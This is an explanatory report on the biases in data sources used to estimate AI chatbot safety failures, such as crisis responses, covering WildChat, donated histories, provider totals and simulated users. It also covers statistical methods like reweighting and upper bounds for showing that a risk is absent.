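By this calculation, about 1.2 million people would have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a single week, 1.2 million would show possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and 560,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI says that these categories overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The total is between 1.2 million, if one group contains the others, and about 3 million, if no one belongs to more than one group.

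Counts also show how much work a safeguard would involve. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages, which would be 10 million of the 20 billion sent each week. At 30 seconds per message, one person could read 4,800 in a 40-hour week, so reading those 10 million would take about 2,100 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

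The 1.2 million counts users flagged by OpenAI's system, not all of whom are necessarily suicidal. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, about 400,000 of them would be false alarms. The figure also omits anyone who only hints at suicide or hides it. It doesn't show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress, since people in crisis also use search engines and telephones.

The estimate covers one week. Over a year, the share could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed these signs every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people did each week. OpenAI's post gives no yearly figure and doesn't specify whether the weekly estimates include teenagers or business accounts.

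OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.05% of user messages in WildChat for self-harm. OpenAI's figure for suicidal thinking in ChatGPT messages is also 0.05%, but the match is probably a coincidence because the two figures use different definitions and cover different groups of users.

OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. A year later it released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The 1.9% figure can't show whether teenagers confide in ChatGPT more than adults do.

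### Opposite policies from the first two sources

A legislator who saw only the *Harvard Business Review* lists might conclude that therapy is the main thing people want from AI, and that every general-purpose assistant should be regulated as a mental health service, perhaps with clinical approval before release. One who saw only OpenAI's message sample might conclude that hardly anyone uses ChatGPT this way, and that rules on emotional harm should apply only to companion apps.

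The lists are good evidence that some people rely on chatbots for emotional support and care a great deal about it. That is enough reason to study the practice, and the posts can supply realistic situations for safety tests. But the lists can't show that therapy is the most common use of AI, because about 96% of the 2025 cases in Zao-Sanders's own data were about something else.

OpenAI's sample is much better evidence about the overall mix of messages. It suggests that relationships and role-play are a small part of what adults send on consumer plans, so a rule that treated every exchange as therapy would mostly affect people doing other things. It doesn't support exempting general-purpose assistants from rules on crises, because that decision depends on how many people are at risk and how often the assistant fails them, and a share of messages measures neither. If ChatGPT responded badly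 to 1% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate, that would be 12,000 people a week.

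## What each source misses and which conclusions it can support

The *Harvard Business Review* lists and OpenAI's message sample suggest opposite policies because they count different things and cover different people. The table compares the gaps in each proxy source for the same target population, which is everyone who uses a mainstream AI assistant at home or at work, including teenagers.

The letters show the kind of evidence behind each entry:

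- M: someone has measured the effect.
- R: the effect follows from a published rule or from the source's design.
- I: the effect is an inference from how the data are produced, and could be wrong.

| Source | People missed | Risky behaviours missed | Behaviours inflated | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search suggestions | People who need to explain their situation (I); speakers of languages nobody collected (R) | Self-harm and drug questions that the engine filters out (R); long conversations and agentic use (R) | Short questions (M) | Failures in crises too low (I) |
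| WildChat | People unwilling to publish their chats (I); people who mainly look things up (M) | Toxic and sexual messages, in the open version (R); long conversations (M); tool use (R) | Writing requests and automated requests (M) | Wrong by about 3× on average, in either direction, for recent OpenAI models (M); worse for failures involving tools (M) |
| Shared links | People who keep their chats private, probably including most business users (I) | Crises, and errors the user never noticed (I) | Funny, impressive or outrageous replies (I) | Private harm too low, absurd answers too high (I) |
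| Donated histories | Under-18s (R); people who refuse to donate (M) | Deleted and temporary chats (R); concealed misuse (I) | Confiding in the chatbot, among Character.AI users (I) | Rare behaviour usually zero, occasionally far too high (I) |
| Chatbot Arena | People who want personal help (I) | Long conversations (M); crises and patient, disguised misuse (I) | Repeated test prompts (M); jailbreaks for sport (I) | Harmful intent too high, distress too low (I) |
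| Anthropic's totals | Business customers, and groups below the threshold (R) | Rare misuse (R); ways around safeguards (M); crises in less common languages (I) | Minor faults with alarming names (I) | Common faults too high, rare dangers too low (I) |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT totals | Under-18s, business users, logged-out users and people who opt out (R) | Deleted chats, banned accounts and Codex (R) | Personal use as a share of all use (I) | Misuse and agentic use too low (I) |
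| OpenRouter's token counts | People who use only consumer apps (R); many who write in languages other than English (M) | Anything after the first 1,000 characters of a prompt (R) | Coding (M); long role-play (I) | Agentic use too high for consumers, distress too low (I) |
| Simulated users | Anyone the researchers did not think of (R) | Harm that builds up over weeks (I) | Clear, cooperative users (M) or unusually persistent ones (I) | Too optimistic with simulated patients (M), too pessimistic with deliberately hard cases (I) |

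Most entries in the last column are inferences, because measuring the direction of an error requires the true rate, which usually only the provider has.

No source covers concealed misuse well. Even complete production logs don't show whether someone who asks for an email about an overdue payment plans to use it in a scam. Teenagers are nearly as hard to study, because the main statistics and donated collections leave them out and WildChat does not record age.

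### Too expert for Microsoft, too casual for Anthropic

Hicke and Tomlinson, at Microsoft, concluded that WildChat contains too many highly proficient "power" users. Anthropic found WildChat more casual and creative than Claude traffic. Both findings can be right because the two groups compared WildChat with different products.

Microsoft's comparison used Bing Copilot, where about half of conversations were simple lookups. Claude attracts more technical work, and in 2024 app development alone made up more than 10% of Claude.ai conversations. WildChat probably falls between the two.

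The two companies also classify creative writing differently. Hicke and Tomlinson group it with professional subjects because Copilot's most active users do more of it, while Anthropic groups it with casual use. Creative writing was far more common on WildChat than on Copilot, so its classification can change whether WildChat use looks more expert or more casual. Anthropic gives no percentages for its comparison, so the size of the difference between WildChat and Claude is unknown.

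WildChat can therefore overestimate how often a failure occurs on one assistant and underestimate it on another. Suppose a model fails in 1% of programming conversations, and these make up 5% of conversations on a search assistant, 15% in a public log and 30% on an assistant popular with developers. Programming failures would then occur in 0.05% of all conversations on the search assistant, 0.15% in the log and 0.30% on the developers' assistant. The log's rate would be three times the true rate for the search assistant and half the true rate for the developers' assistant.

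*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) covers about 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. Work made up 14% of use on the Gemini app and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, compared with 27% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025. English accounted for about a third of conversations. WildChat's share of work use probably exceeds Google's by even more than it exceeds ChatGPT's, though Google and OpenAI define work differently.

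### What reweighting can and can't fix

If a source has the wrong mix of conversations, an evaluator can give some of them more weight. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) uses the standard formula to make a pool of annotators resemble a population:

weight of a group = its share of the target population / its share of the source

If crisis conversations make up 0.2% of the target but 0.02% of the source, each one gets a weight of 10. All other conversations get a weight just below 1.

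Weighting corrects the mix of conversations but adds no information about crises. A source with 100,000 conversations would contain only 20 crisis conversations. If the model fails in two of them, its estimated failure rate in crises is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. If crises are weighted to 0.2% of conversations, they contribute an estimated 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate, with an interval of about 0.002 to 0.06.

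Measuring a 10% failure rate to within three percentage points would take about 385 crisis conversations. If these make up 0.02% of the source, finding that many would take a sample of about 1.9 million conversations.

Searching for the rare conversations takes less work, as long as the evaluator keeps them apart from the random sample. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long histories of real conversations, does this for messages that a model can answer properly only if it remembers earlier ones. In a sample drawn without regard to memory, 40 of 1,169 usable messages (3.4%) needed it. A search of the remaining messages then added 364 more. Pooling the two sets would give a rate of 26%, so the study calculates rates for the traffic from the first set only.

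An evaluator could use a random sample of conversations to estimate what share involve a crisis, and a larger set of crisis conversations found by searching to estimate how often the model fails in them. But if the search finds only conversations in which people mention suicide explicitly, the failure rate will apply only to those conversations.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reweights a sample of web pages and states that this method assumes the researcher knows how large each group is in the target population and that the sampled members of each group resemble the unsampled ones.

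Outsiders often can't meet the first condition. If crises make up 0.1% of the target rather than 0.2%, the correct weight is 5, and a weight of 10 doubles their contribution. The second condition is harder to check. If the source's crisis conversations are shorter and easier than the target's, the estimated failure rate will be too low even with the correct weight. Suh and Chang found that most of the detectable difference between chat collections remained after they matched topic, task and length.

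Reweighting can't correct for a group with no members in the sample, because the formula would divide by zero. If crisis conversations are missing, an evaluator might merge them with other health conversations to get an estimate, but this assumes that the model responds equally well to someone who is suicidal and someone with a rash.

Weighting a good sample to match the wrong population can make it worse. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed people who use AI and weighted the sample to match AI users. Weighting it to match all adults would have made it look more like people who don't use AI.

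Reweighting can work well when two collections differ mainly in something that both record. *sharetrawl* flagged 6.22% of its own conversations and 4.49% of a set from ShareChat, and attributes the gap mainly to the mix of platforms. The earlier adjustment for platform mix predicted about 4.5% for the ShareChat set. However, both collections consist of shared links, so this doesn't show that either could be reweighted to match the platforms' private traffic.

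Weights can come from a classifier instead of a list of categories. Suh and Chang's method weights each conversation by s/(1 − s), where s is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the conversation belongs to the target collection. A conversation with a probability of 80% gets 16 times the weight of one with 20%. This method can detect differences in wording that no category describes, but the classifier needs examples from the target collection.

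### Linking chats to other information about users

Survey data can help correct for who donates. Zhang and colleagues had survey answers from Character.AI users who kept their chats private as well as from those who donated them, and found that the heaviest users were less likely to donate. They adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and adds a correction to the analysis of the donated chats. In its standard form:

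expected outcome for a donor = βx + ρσλ(γz)

Here x stands for characteristics that affect an outcome such as well-being, and z for those that affect donation. The term λ is larger for people who seemed unlikely to donate, and σ is the spread of the outcome that x leaves unexplained. The correlation between unmeasured reasons for donating and the outcome is ρ, and the correction disappears if ρ is zero.

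The model works best when some factor affects donation but doesn't directly affect the outcome. Otherwise, the correction depends heavily on assumptions about the shape of the data. Being single is one predictor of donation, but it could plausibly affect well-being too.

A provider can link survey answers to a user's full activity without asking the user to donate data. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed heavy users and a comparison group a pop-up survey about whether ChatGPT felt more like a tool or a companion. It linked the answers to their accounts and used privacy-preserving methods to analyse their conversations. People could ignore the survey. It also appeared only on the website, while ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey could have missed some voice users.

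Linking survey answers to chat histories can reveal differences between what people report and what they do. In the survey that accompanied InVivoGPT (Karnam et al.), participants most often named learning and education as a main use of ChatGPT (71%), but the most common topic in their histories was health.

Each extra step loses people, though. The follow-up in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* ended up with ChatGPT histories from 425 people, 15% of the original group. The study describes its final sample as a "multiply selected cohort".

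Researchers can also compare two sources with different weaknesses. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 145 donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, along with 386 from an experiment in which 110 people talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot weekly for four weeks. The donors chose what to share, while the experiment recorded everyone but in an artificial set-up. If a behaviour appears in both, selective sharing is unlikely to be the only explanation.

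When the sources disagree, the reason can be hard to find. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares ShareChat with WildChat but warns that the two differ in collection method, geography and model version all at once.

### Showing that a failure exists

A biased source can still show that a failure exists, because one confirmed case is enough. Shared links, Arena's attacks and logs from people who report harm are good places to look for failures because they contain many unusual conversations. Search suggestions and simulated users can show that a model is capable of a failure, but not that it has happened to a real user.

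Reports from relatives can cover people who would never donate their chats. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm, and its form for second-hand accounts lets a parent, sibling or partner describe what happened and say whether the person was a minor. These reports can alert researchers to a problem, but researchers need the transcript to confirm what the chatbot wrote.

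Provider totals are less useful for finding new failures, because a failure shows up only if someone asks a question that would reveal it and enough users encounter it for the result to pass the aggregation threshold.

### Estimating how often a failure occurs

Estimating how often something happens requires a denominator from the target population, so provider logs are the best source if the provider states what unit it counted and what it left out. Outsiders can replay WildChat conversations to roughly estimate how often ordinary chat failures occur. However, these estimates were off by about 3× on average, which is too imprecise to check whether a failure rate stays within a strict limit, and failures involving tools were much harder to predict.

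Large panels of volunteers are better for measuring what people talk about. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* collected a year of ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 people in the United States and reports on 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults. About 10% of conversations were mainly about health. When a classifier checked every conversation for health, including emotional support, the share was 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of those, or about 4% of all conversations.

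A behaviour found in one user in 1,000 should appear in about 66 of the panel's members, while a sample of 300 people would probably miss it. But the members chose to join, so the panel's size does not make it representative of American users. Its totals show what people asked about, not how often ChatGPT's answers were harmful.

Simulated users and hand-picked cases can't supply a frequency without another source to show how common the tested situation is.

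### Comparing models

Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one's true failure rate, because both models can answer the same prompts. WildChat, Arena prompts, search suggestions and simulated users can all support this comparison for the situations they contain.

Separate logs for each model are much weaker evidence of differences between the models. *sharetrawl* reports a higher flagged rate for Grok than for Perplexity, but Grok's users may ask for different things or share different conversations. A fair test would give both products the same requests.

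Even when both models are tested on identical prompts, the mix of prompts can change which one looks safer. In the earlier example, the successor did worse in crises but better elsewhere, so it looks safer overall only when crises make up less than about 0.05% of traffic.

Evaluators should report results for each important group of users as well as the overall score. If one model does better in every group, changing the mix of groups can't reverse the ranking. Otherwise, the choice of model depends on who uses the assistant and how serious each failure is.

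### Finding out how one group fares

A conclusion about a group requires a source that identifies the group's members and includes enough of them. If a language accounts for 1% of crisis conversations, the sample with 20 such conversations would probably include none in that language.

Donated histories are useful because researchers can ask donors about themselves. A Rutgers University study of these histories found that mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. That comparison isn't possible with logs that lack information about their users, but it doesn't show whether mothers and fathers got equally good advice.

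*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* examines the advice ChatGPT gave users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. India supplies about 44% of the conversations, so a single failure rate for all four countries could hide a problem in Nigeria, Brazil or Pakistan. The participants were crowdworkers, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who used the same panel, note that the panel misses people who mainly reach AI through WhatsApp, search engines or Gemini. The data are better evidence about crowdworkers in these countries who use ChatGPT than about everyone there who gets health advice from AI.

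Simulation can test how chatbots treat groups that are missing from the logs. The SIM-VAIL audit, described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), tested nine chatbots with the same set of simulated vulnerable users, so researchers can compare how a model treats, for example, simulated users with psychosis and those with depression. But each conversation had at most ten turns, and researchers would still need evidence from real people to know whether the simulated users behaved realistically.

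For teenagers, a cautious study could combine surveys about what they use AI for, simulated conversations based on those uses, and real chats donated with suitable consent and safeguards. For business users, the provider or employer would normally have to supply the data. Tests of agentic use also need the files and tool results, because the chat transcript alone may not show what the model changed.

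### Showing that a risk is absent

Absence is the hardest conclusion to support, because the failure could be in any conversation that the source omits. If a test finds no failures, a cautious 95% upper bound for the whole target population is:

upper bound ≈ u + (1 − u) × 3/(n × d)

Here u is the share of the target that the source doesn't cover, n is the number of independent test conversations, and d is the share of failures that the grader detects. The first term is the worst case, in which the model fails in every conversation outside the source. The second term applies the rule of three to the conversations the source covers, provided the sample represents them.

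With full coverage, 100,000 conversations and a perfect grader, the bound is 0.003%. If the source misses 0.1% of the target, the bound rises to about 0.103%. Testing ten million conversations would reduce it only to slightly above 0.1%, because a larger sample from the same source still misses that 0.1%.

The worst case is usually too pessimistic, since a model is unlikely to fail in every missing conversation. But evaluators need evidence about those conversations, which are often the riskiest, before assuming a lower failure rate.

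Researchers may widen the gap between chat logs and real use when they clean the data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat, removed immediate refusals and anything labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then sampled 100,000 of the rest. This filtering makes sense for studying failures that ordinary users don't notice, but finding no successful jailbreaks in the sample would be no evidence that jailbreaks don't work.

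Provider totals have the same problem at a much larger scale. Software removed health information from the conversations before any analysis, and Iscenko and colleagues discarded every cluster with fewer than ten users. They then sorted personal use into categories from an American time-use survey. A study like this could easily show no sign of suicidal conversations, even if the sample contained many.

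The strongest evidence that an assistant has no failures would come from a provider that tested random samples of all its traffic, searched separately for rare dangers, simulated situations too rare to find, and let outsiders check the grader. Even this evidence could only support an upper limit on how often failures occur, and only for the kinds the grader can recognise. A claim based on public data has to be narrower, such as "no failures found in 100,000 conversations from the open version of WildChat", and has to include the grader's detection rate.
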